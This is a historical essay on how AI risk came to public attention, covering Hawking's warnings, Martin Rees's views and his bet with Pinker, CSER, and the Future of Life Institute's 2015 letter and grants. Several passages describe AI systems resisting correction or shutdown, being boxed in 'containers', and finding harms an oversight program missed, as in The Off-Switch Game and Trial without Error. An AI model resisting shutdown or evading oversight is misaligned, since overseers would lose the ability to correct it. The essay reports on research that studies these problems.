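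The Monitor asked experts what they thought. Bostrom agreed that humanity might need much better global governance. Edward Felten of Princeton saw no sound basis in computer science for expecting machine intelligence to accelerate suddenly. Felten's was the most important technical reply Hawking received, because the intelligence explosion was Hawking's main reason for thinking that people could lose control of AI. Hawking repeated the claim in his last book without answering the objection.

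He gave Wired a different reason that autumn. He argued that because people already design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that improves and copies itself, and that this AI will be a new form of life that outperforms humans. In this scenario someone creates the danger deliberately, and better engineering by everyone else would not remove it. International Business Times' *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace humans altogether'* quoted him as fearing that AI "may" replace people, while Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that he thought robots one day would.

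A few days later, on 6 November, he spoke by video to 15,000 people at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He had been invited by Feedzai, a company that sells AI for preventing fraud. Feedzai's chief executive used the occasion to promote a code of ethics for AI, according to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017). In the talk, which Ingham quotes at length in *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking called himself an optimist and recommended best practice, effective management and research across fields from law to computer security. He also summarised a draft report in the European Parliament that called for rules on robots, and International Business Times presented this as his own appeal for legislation.

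In the same talk he said that people could not know whether AI would infinitely help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. Carpenter, whom the BBC had quoted as the optimist, had used almost the same words in 2014. *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017), on the trade site Retail Customer Experience, then quoted the remark as evidence of Hawking's pessimism.

Some reporters did better. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, gave Hawking's hopes as much room as his fears. After Hawking's death, Frank, who covered AI for VentureBeat, worried that people would remember only which side Hawking had been on. We cannot tell from a handful of headlines how typical the distortion was, let alone whether the coverage changed anyone's mind about AI.

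### The last book

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking died. Its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, is largely assembled from his earlier statements. It repeats the comparisons with ants and aliens, and the aliens send a "text message", as in the version Wei quoted but not in The Independent's. It also includes Carpenter, unnamed, among the "others" who believe people can stay in command for "a decently long time". Hawking, a self-described optimist, adds that he is "not so sure". The science writer Michael Brooks found the remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", according to Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018). The reuse of earlier statements probably explains his reaction.

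The chapter gives a new argument that machines can surpass people. Hawking wrote that an earthworm's brain works in much the same way as a computer, and that evolution implies no qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a human one. He concluded that computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence. The claim about evolution is weak because gradual evolution can produce abilities that the ancestor lacked altogether, such as language. Hawking's 2014 argument from physics, which the chapter repeats, does not depend on that claim.

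He also predicted that if computers kept doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they would probably overtake human intelligence within the next hundred years. A century of doubling at that rate would multiply computing power by about a hundred billion billion, so his estimate left an enormous margin. The Washington Times (2018) summed up the book as a warning that artificially intelligent beings "will soon rule".

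He was more specific about weapons than before. He asked whether anyone wanted cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", sold to criminals and terrorists. Automated trading had contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, and he wondered what a similar failure would look like between armed forces. He was more optimistic about the economy. In the 2014 article, he and his co-authors had expected great wealth and great dislocation, but in the book AI may bring "great prosperity and equality". The book was published after his death, so it is hard to know whether he had changed his mind or an editor had changed the wording.

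The publisher reissued the chapter as a £5.99 paperback, Hawking's *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (2022), about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hawking's sentence from the BBC then circulated again. In 2024 Jones, writing for the website LADbible, dated it to 2012 and said Hawking had known the dangers of generative AI. But Hawking had been talking about machines that could match or surpass people, which did not exist in either year.

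### How the claims have held up

Most of Hawking's claims had no date, which makes them hard to test. The clearest near-term forecast in the 2018 chapter, that about thirty cities would have more than ten million people by 2025, was roughly right but unrelated to AI. He also expected quantum computers to revolutionise AI with exponentially faster speeds. They have not, and the major advances since 2018 came from neural networks running on conventional chips. His estimate of a hundred years for machines to overtake people now looks very cautious, given what AI has already done in mathematics.

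Hawking kept complaining that hardly anyone was studying the risks, though he acknowledged that this was becoming less true. His fear of cheap autonomous weapons has held up better. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use inexpensive drones in huge numbers, and some can home in on a target without a pilot.

AI has not "taken off on its own" in the sense Hawking meant, because people still decide what to train and pay for the chips. But in July 2026, developers warned that they could be close to automating AI research, the threshold he had named on Reddit eleven years earlier. If they are right, Felten's objection will soon be properly tested.

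Hawking's distinction between malice and competence is the most useful thing he said about AI, though part of it needs updating. He told the biologist that an AI could have any goal because it would be designed rather than evolved. But a modern system's goals come from training, which somewhat resembles natural selection and draws on a vast amount of human writing. Such a system could pick up drives that nobody intended, including some that the biologist thought only living things would have.

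## Martin Rees on catastrophic technological risk

Rees was warning about new technology eleven years before the 2014 article, and he has always worried more about people than about machines. While Hawking feared a machine too good at pursuing the wrong goal, Rees mostly fears that a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a lone hacker will cause harm that spreads around the world, whether through malice or by mistake. He thinks AI could make such disasters worse, but he doubts that it will take over soon.

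### The fifty-fifty estimate

Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). In it he put the odds at no better than even that "our present civilisation on Earth will survive to the end of the present century" (quoted in Yetman 2026, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*). People often misremember this as a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. Even a podcast summary on the website of CSER, the Cambridge centre Rees co-founded, gives "human beings" a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100.

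Rees's estimate that civilisation had "no better than" even odds of surviving the century was the most famous number in this debate before 2014, but it did not measure existential risk. Civilisation could collapse while many people survived and later rebuilt it, which Bostrom's classification would count as a terrible but endurable disaster. The estimate was also an upper limit, so the odds of survival could be worse.

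Rees based the figure on judgement, not a formula. He pointed out that technology, more than nature, had caused the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons "cannot be un-invented", and he thought genetic engineering might be even more dangerous, through engineered weapons, escaped germs or the destruction of crops. He also discussed nanotechnology, advanced computing and, more controversially, accidents at particle colliders. He wanted worldwide regulation, and thought that scientists should run experiments with a conceivable "doomsday downside" only if the public approved.

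Rees's case depends heavily on the number of people who could cause a disaster. Building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous facilities, but someone could engineer a pathogen in a small laboratory with equipment that also has innocent uses. If a million people had the means, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, it would be about 1 per cent. Rees had good reasons to think that the number of capable people was growing, but nobody knows how likely each of them is to cause a catastrophe, and the overall risk depends just as much on that probability.

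Civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence against Rees's estimate. A 50 per cent risk spread evenly over the rest of the century comes to about 0.7 per cent a year, which would have given civilisation roughly an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026. If the risk grows as technology improves, the chance of surviving this long was higher.

Rees has kept the same broad view since. He discussed *On the Future* (2018) as a technical optimist and a political pessimist, according to the Big Picture Science radio programme *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expects science to deliver enormous benefits but doubts that governments will manage the dangers. *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022) deals more with the politics and argues that decisions about how to apply science should be made through wide public debate. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a collection he co-edited, he wrote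 that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species can determine the biosphere's future. More recently, he told the podcast Keen On America that the danger of a catastrophe within the next two decades is "perhaps higher than it's ever been".

### The bet with Steven Pinker

One of Rees's predictions looked much easier to test. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers on important questions, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

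Under the terms described in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, the two would use the highest casualty figure from a short list of health authorities, ideally including people who needed hospital treatment and excluding indirect deaths. The terms did not specify how to decide whether an outbreak had come from a laboratory, and the outcome turned out to depend entirely on that question.

Pinker gave several reasons for expecting to win. He said that people overrate disasters they can easily imagine, that they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, and that predictions of doom have a dismal record. Biological attacks had also been rare and small. He cited a religious cult that made 751 people ill in Oregon without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the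 knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Here he was challenging the weak point in Rees's case, the chance that any one capable person would carry out such an attack.

Rees replied in a joint article with Pinker for the New Statesman, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). He accepted that life had been getting safer and healthier, but compared this to an investment that gains a little every year and then loses everything in a crash. When rare, extreme events account for most of the danger, a long run of good years is weak evidence about the next one. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics follow this pattern, in which catastrophes are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely, so the two disagreed mainly about the probability. Rees's reply is a good reason to distrust reassuring trends, but it doesn't support an estimate of 50 per cent over one of, say, 5 per cent.

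Covid-19 killed about 1.8 million people in 2020, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still possible and immediately agreed to wait. In June 2021, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* nonetheless declared that Rees had clearly won.

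They eventually agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took the criterion and the deadline from *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, a question on Metaculus, the forecasting platform that Aguirre co-founded. Forecasters there put the chance at 1 per cent. The question resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

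The science writer Ridley, a friend of both men and a prominent supporter of the laboratory theory, had complained in the Spectator that December that this was the wrong result. He found that none of the agencies on the list was ever likely to commit itself. China's would not blame China, several others had expressed no view, and Public Health England no longer existed. Rees told him that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6, so he expected to win a bet he thought he probably deserved to lose. Pinker replied in *Betting men* (2024) that neither man had foreseen such an ambiguous chain of events, and he agreed with Ridley that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

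The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Members of a World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to their account in *COVID's origins* (University of Nebraska Medical Center). Rees had told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out, because finding someone to blame would worsen relations between the United States and China.

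Neither outcome of the bet would have been strong evidence for or against Rees's odds for civilisation this century. A million casualties is about one person in 8,000, and Covid-19 did far more damage without bringing civilisation down. A proven leak would have shown that his fear of laboratory accidents was justified, which is a narrower and more useful claim. The bet also shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a catastrophe afterwards, even when both sides act in good faith.

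### Fragile networks before superintelligence

Rees applies much the same reasoning to AI. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that talk of "human extinction" from experts such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton "may be an exaggeration". He was more concerned that electricity grids, satellite navigation or the internet could break down or be sabotaged, and that the failure would cascade around the world. He called this the biggest scare of the coming decades. Controlling this threat would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because writing a computer virus requires no conspicuous factory.

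He was blunter on Keen On America, where he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and said that society could collapse within "two or three days" of a major network failure. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries, and most of the affected services recovered within days. But the power stayed on throughout, and a long power failure would be much harder to recover from, because nearly every repair depends on electricity.

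Rees's worries about AI used to include more everyday harms. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he objected to algorithms that help decide a prison sentence, an operation or a credit rating without giving reasons that the person affected can challenge. He also warned about fake videos and strangers using facial recognition. He expected machines to replace accountants and programmers sooner than plumbers and gardeners, and wanted governments to spend the proceeds of automation on hiring many more carers and paying them better.

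In the same speech, Rees gave his clearest reason for doubting that machines would soon rival people. He said that a computer learns a game by playing millions of rounds, but to learn about human behaviour it would have to watch real people in homes and workplaces, where events happen too slowly to give it enough data. He thought machines might never overcome this barrier. His argument is weaker now, because language models have got around much of the barrier by learning from text that people had already written. Rees added that if machines ever did overcome it, their much faster reactions could give them an advantage over us. He took no side between DeepMind's optimists and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected such machines to remain science fiction for a long time.

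In 2026 Rees gave no new reason for discounting an AI takeover, though speakers had only about two minutes each. Other peers were more alarmed. Lord Watson said that humans "lose control" when AI systems develop further AI systems by themselves. Lord Tarassenko noted that Anthropic put the chance of AI improving itself in this way by 2028 at more than 50 per cent, and he wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to become an independent statutory body. Lord Clement-Jones said that Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio were not alarmists, because "they are the people who built it".

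Rees is much less worried about superintelligence than Hawking was or Tegmark is. Hawking's main scenario was an intelligence explosion, and Tegmark's institute has called for a ban on superintelligence. Rees's scenarios don't require a machine to exceed human ability or have goals of its own. A fairly simple program that runs a power grid could fail, and a criminal could use an obedient program to attack the grid. Aguirre's proposal to build only Tool AI would therefore not prevent most of what Rees fears. Sturdier networks would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control.

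Rees's doubts concern the near term. He is open to machines eventually replacing people, and Podchaser's *Martin Rees* (2025) lists an interview with him titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

### The Astronomer Royal

Charles II created the office of Astronomer Royal in 1675 for the person who ran his new observatory at Greenwich. The job of running the observatory went to someone else in 1972, and the title has been honorary ever since. Rees held it for thirty years. It gave him no department, budget or say over technology policy, but it was a very good way to introduce him. The New Statesman printed it under his article with Pinker, and The Star used it when announcing that he had won.

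In a UK Parliament podcast interview with the Lord Speaker, Rees said that people who learn he is an astronomer always ask whether we are alone in the universe. He answered that we should keep an open mind because we don't know. He was bolder about the future of civilisation, although the evidence on that is arguably not much better.

Rees could speak in Parliament because he has been a life peer since 2005, sitting as a crossbencher, without a party. By the time he spoke in June 2026, he had given up the title of Astronomer Royal.

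### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Cambridge centre grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge. Tallinn said that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone so practical took the danger so seriously. He brought Tallinn together with Rees, who had already written a book on catastrophe and was highly respected in Cambridge, and the three founded the centre in 2012.

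Tallinn helped pay for the early work. Later money came largely from charitable foundations, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a programme on managing extreme technological risks. Like Rees's own interests, the centre's work extends well beyond AI. Its researchers have studied biological weapons, the loss of species and schemes to cool the climate. They also had about 30 European and American experts identify 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and presented the results to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member countries. The centre also helped set up a cross-party group of parliamentarians in Westminster on future generations.

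The centre helped to organise the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI, and the Leverhulme centre that Hawking opened the next year was its first spin-off. Its best-known publication on AI is probably *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which it produced with Oxford researchers and others. The report, which Rees summarised for the Lords, describes how AI could make cyberattacks cheap enough for more people to carry out, help attackers to coordinate drones, and let governments or propagandists target surveillance and misinformation more precisely. These threats are very close to what Rees himself fears, and none of them involves a machine with its own aims.

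Other work from the centre gives more weight to loss of control than he does. The centre has run a series of conferences on decision theory and AI safety, and *The Era of Global Risk* has a chapter by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone on how "AI existential safety" became an academic discipline. A 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, which won a prize at a leading conference on AI ethics, argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because developers who believe they are in one have a reason to cut corners on safety.

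## The founding of the Future of Life Institute, the 2015 letter and the first grants

The Cambridge centre employs its own researchers, but the Future of Life Institute did very little research at first. It raised money and gave it to outside researchers, as Tegmark and Aguirre had been doing in physics since the mid-2000s.

### A fund for unfashionable physics

Tegmark launched the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) in October 2005, at a Berkeley symposium for the physicist Charles Townes's 90th birthday. The institute funds research on fundamental questions about the universe. Schwarzschild (2005) reported in *Foundational Questions Institute* that the John Templeton Foundation would provide about $6 million over the first four years.

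Aguirre, who ran FQXi with Tegmark, explained in a guest post on a physics blog (Carroll and Aguirre's *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*) that projects had to be rigorous but too speculative or risky to get money elsewhere. Some physicists thought that if such work were worth doing, the usual agencies would already fund it. Others distrusted Templeton, which promotes dialogue between science and religion. Aguirre replied that donors had no say over individual grants. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and he and Tegmark made the decisions.

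The AI grants of 2015 had much the same design, with a private donor, an unfashionable question, an open call and a panel of experts. An essay contest that FQXi ran in 2014 links it more directly to the new institute. The contest, which Tallinn helped to pay for, was on how humanity should steer the future. In a sceptical post on Overcoming Bias, *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the contest's question about how humanity should "steer its own course". The same phrase appears in the institute's mission statement, which CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reproduces. Hanson entered the contest anyway, and the institute invited him to its first conference.

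The five founders launched the Future of Life Institute in an MIT lecture hall on 24 May 2014, about three weeks after Hawking's article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists a panel of five speakers, chaired by the actor Alan Alda. Two of the speakers were geneticists, and a third discussed the economy. Only Wilczek and Tallinn were there mainly to talk about AI, Wilczek about autonomous weapons and Tallinn about long-term scenarios.

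AI was one concern among several, and it did not seem urgent. Aguirre recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025) that AGI had looked decades away, or some thought centuries, which made it a "pleasantly abstract" subject. The founders had almost no paid staff. Volunteers did most of the work, and Krakovna coordinated them.

### Four days in Puerto Rico

The institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark was the only physicist on the eleven-member organising committee. Nearly all the others were leading figures in AI, including Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the three founders of DeepMind, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Their involvement made it hard to dismiss the meeting as outsiders lecturing AI researchers.

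Tallinn paid for the meeting. The 79 participants included Musk, AI professors, company researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers, and people who had worried about superintelligence for years, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

As at Pugwash, the discussions were private. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat what a participant said without permission. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. On the two full days, people also had more than two hours after lunch for small-group discussions on the beach. One session dealt with the economy, one with how and when people might build human-level AI, and one with law and ethics. The remaining session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was the only one mainly about the scenario that worried Hawking. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks in that session.

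Nate Soares, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He published this the day before a fundraising drive, so he had a reason to be upbeat. Agreeing that challenges lie ahead is also much weaker than agreeing that humanity is in danger. Several speakers later released their slides, but the discussions stayed private, so the best evidence of what participants agreed on is the letter that followed.

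### The letter and its research agenda

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 January 2015. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they "do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and its strongest warning is a reference to "potential pitfalls".

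More than 8,000 people signed the letter within about a year, and it now has 11,251 signatures. AI Magazine printed the text as a letter to the editor, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with ten people from AI research and industry listed as authors. Tegmark, the letter's listed contact for questions, was not one of the ten.

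Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the details in a companion paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which they drafted with help from people at the conference. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper sets out a short-term and a long-term agenda. The short-term agenda includes a good deal of economics and law, including questions such as which jobs machines will take first and who should pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. The long-term agenda is about systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The paper groups the technical problems in both agendas under verification, validity, security and control.

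Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly. The most rigorous method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precisely written specification. The paper's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it matches its specification. AI systems are harder to verify because they learn and because they operate in surroundings their designers only partly know. An AI that rewrites itself, but adopts a new version only if it can prove that version safe, faces a further problem. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor using the same rules of reasoning will be reliable.

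A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and his co-authors call the second kind of problem validity. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator has the same flaw. A proof cannot fix this, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirements against. For more capable systems, they suggest having the machine work out what people want by watching what they do.

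Security is about deliberate manipulation, for instance by hackers who exploit a bug such as Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that researchers disclosed in 2014. In the long-term agenda, the threat may come from the AI itself. If engineers cannot be sure what an advanced AI will do, they may want to run it in a sealed "container", which they then have to defend against the AI.

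The last heading, control, covers what people can do if a running system turns out to be wrong. A near-term example is how an automated car should hand over control to its driver. The long-term problem is that a system might resist correction, as Bostrom had predicted, and could even stop people from switching it off. Researchers call a system without this tendency *corrigible*, and Russell and his co-authors thought progress towards building one was feasible.

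"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified its long-term agenda by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses although a fire is unlikely, and the paper argued that a modest investment in research likewise makes sense if the chance of very powerful AI is merely "non-negligible". It also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That example tells us little about AI, since experts have also been right to dismiss many things. The insurance comparison is better, but an insurer pays after a fire, whereas research reduces the risk only if it works. The value of the research is roughly the probability of a disaster, times the damage, times the fraction of the risk that the research removes, and in 2015 nobody had a good estimate of that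 fraction.

### Why AI researchers could sign it

The signatories included Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has since become one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk from AI, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni thought press coverage of AI's alleged dangers was unfairly damaging the field. Both could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky because it contained no claims about when superintelligence would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

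The letter was also easy to sign. Its signatories called for more research and did not call for any limit on AI development. AI researchers, economists and lawyers were already doing much of this research, and people rarely object to more funding for their own field. Even so, some critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell and his co-authors rejected.

Some of the groundwork for the 2015 letter dated from 2008–09, when Horvitz and Selman chaired a panel for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel's members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The letter asked researchers to endorse a very similar position, so a signature is good evidence that someone thought AI safety deserved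 study but almost no evidence that they feared extinction.

### Distributing the money

Soon after the conference Musk announced a gift of $10 million. He gave the letter as his reason and said he agreed with leading AI researchers who were "saying that AI safety is important". The institute set aside $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants and invited proposals for research projects and a policy centre.

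The institute received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) on 30 March that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June to choose the winners. On 1 July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 winners, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015).

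The extra $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that had recently made AI risk one of its priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff had seen more good proposals than $6 million would cover, and that they wanted the field's first formal competition to go well so that talented applicants would not give up on the subject. Their money also solved a practical problem, because Musk's had to be paid out in equal instalments of $2 million a year for three years, and any project shorter than that would have left some of it unspent.

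The published totals for the grants do not match. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7,186,000, which is presumably the basis for the "about $7 million" in the announcement and the $7.1 million in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). But the 37 awards listed in that report add up to $6,704,830, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million. Most likely, the highest figure is the money available, the middle one is what the panel recommended and the lowest is what the teams eventually received. This is a guess, but none of the differences is large enough to matter here. The other $4 million of Musk's gift was for later work.

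Open Philanthropy criticized the tight schedule and the institute's advice to finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong teams dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason the winners included so little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. That turned out to be a serious gap, because nearly all the major advances in AI since then have come from deep learning.

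The field was also so small that conflicts of interest were hard to avoid. Dewey helped run the competition while working at Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom won the largest award. Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi were on the conference's organising committee and also won grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the head of MIRI, which won a grant too, shared a house with two staff members of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. Open Philanthropy staff sat in on the panel's final meeting and thought the decisions reflected the quality of the proposals, but these staff had close ties to many of the people involved.

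### Five of the projects

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant, more than a fifth of the total, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. Its achievements are hard to separate from those of the rest of his Future of Humanity Institute. A group at the institute that studied how governments and companies should handle AI became independent in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the institute closed in 2024.

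The largest award to a single project was $342,727, for Russell's work on value alignment at Berkeley. The institute was one of several funders of *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper on the problem of control by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues. *The Off-Switch Game* considers a robot that can take an action worth an amount *u* to its owner but does not know *u*. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*u*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the owner will allow the action when *u* is positive and switch the robot off when *u* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. For example, if *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5.

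So a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to leave the off switch alone. This answers Bostrom, who had assumed a machine with a definite top goal, but only under certain conditions. A robot that is certain of *u* gains nothing by waiting, and if the owner often makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring the owner. The paper also does not show how to give a neural network the right kind of uncertainty.

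Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for algorithms that infer what people want from what they do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, earlier methods assumed that people always choose the best available action, an assumption that fails when people procrastinate. The grant also paid for *Trial without Error*, a 2017 experiment on human oversight. For about four hours, a person watched an AI learn to play Atari games and blocked catastrophic moves. A second program then learned to do the blocking. It prevented every simple catastrophe, but the AI found ways to cause more complex ones that the second program failed to block. Evans and his colleagues concluded that their method would need far too much human labour in more demanding settings.

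Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, got $50,000 to study systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted without needing approval for every step. He later joined OpenAI and was the lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Companies adapted that technique to make chatbots such as ChatGPT helpful. The grant can't be credited with this, but it supported the right person early. People still dispute whether the technique has mainly made AI safer or mainly made it easier to sell.

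The smaller awards paid for little research time. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace wrote that her $49,310, together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over. Her project, which studied when human-level AI might arrive, later surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about their expectations, again with some money from the Future of Life Institute. The results became one of the most widely quoted sources on the subject.

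### Open Philanthropy's second look

Open Philanthropy published a review when the projects had been running for a year and a half. By then, according to the institute, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures don't show whether the work had made AI safer.

The reviewers tried to estimate what would have happened without the competition. Dewey, who had since moved to Open Philanthropy, thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He found nine others promising and thought they probably would not have happened otherwise. But some of the six policy and strategy projects might well have gone ahead anyway, as might the eight grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and had taken up AI risk early. Dewey had not studied the projects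 in depth and put little confidence in these judgements. He had also helped to run the competition he was assessing.

Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers would relabel work they already planned to do as AI safety. The broad agenda that had attracted thousands of signatures made this easy. If verification, economics and privacy all count as safety, many researchers can apply for grants without changing what they do.

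To assess their own contribution, the reviewers also looked at the roughly eight of the 37 projects that had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to give money. Six had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who now runs Anthropic, reviewed proposals for the competition. He argued for 11 in the first round, of which 10 advanced and four eventually won grants.

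The letter may have influenced government funding more than the grants did. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a Pentagon programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but it had no specific evidence.

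### A new field or a growing one?

Soares thought that people might one day regard Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. By his count, fewer than five people in the world had been working on the problem full-time a year earlier. The grant competition drew about 300 applications, which would be an enormous increase if his count was roughly right, but the two figures are not directly comparable. He counted only people who worked on alignment in a narrow sense, whereas most of the applicants were established academics in neighbouring subjects.

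Interest was also growing before the institute did anything. MIRI noticed this in 2014 and credited the later growth to both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the conference. Stanford had announced a hundred-year study of AI that included loss of control among its topics. The institute's annual report lists AAAI's first workshop on AI and ethics among the results of its conference, letters and grants, but the workshop was in late January 2015, only three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. Academics plan such events months in advance, and Tegmark had written a paper for it.

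The institute made the subject respectable sooner than it would otherwise have been, by getting the heads of AI's main societies and laboratories to endorse it publicly and then offering their colleagues money. It did not create the questions or most of the interest in them. The 2015 agenda also had some lasting use, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long technical agenda on existential risk, presented many of its own research directions as ways of pursuing the 2015 priorities.

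The institute's grants were small compared with what others soon committed. In December 2015 Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI, which aimed both to build advanced AI and to make it safe. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, had also attended the Puerto Rico conference. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, nearly as much as the Future of Life Institute had divided among 37 teams. Selman and Michael Wellman, who had both won grants in 2015, joined him there.

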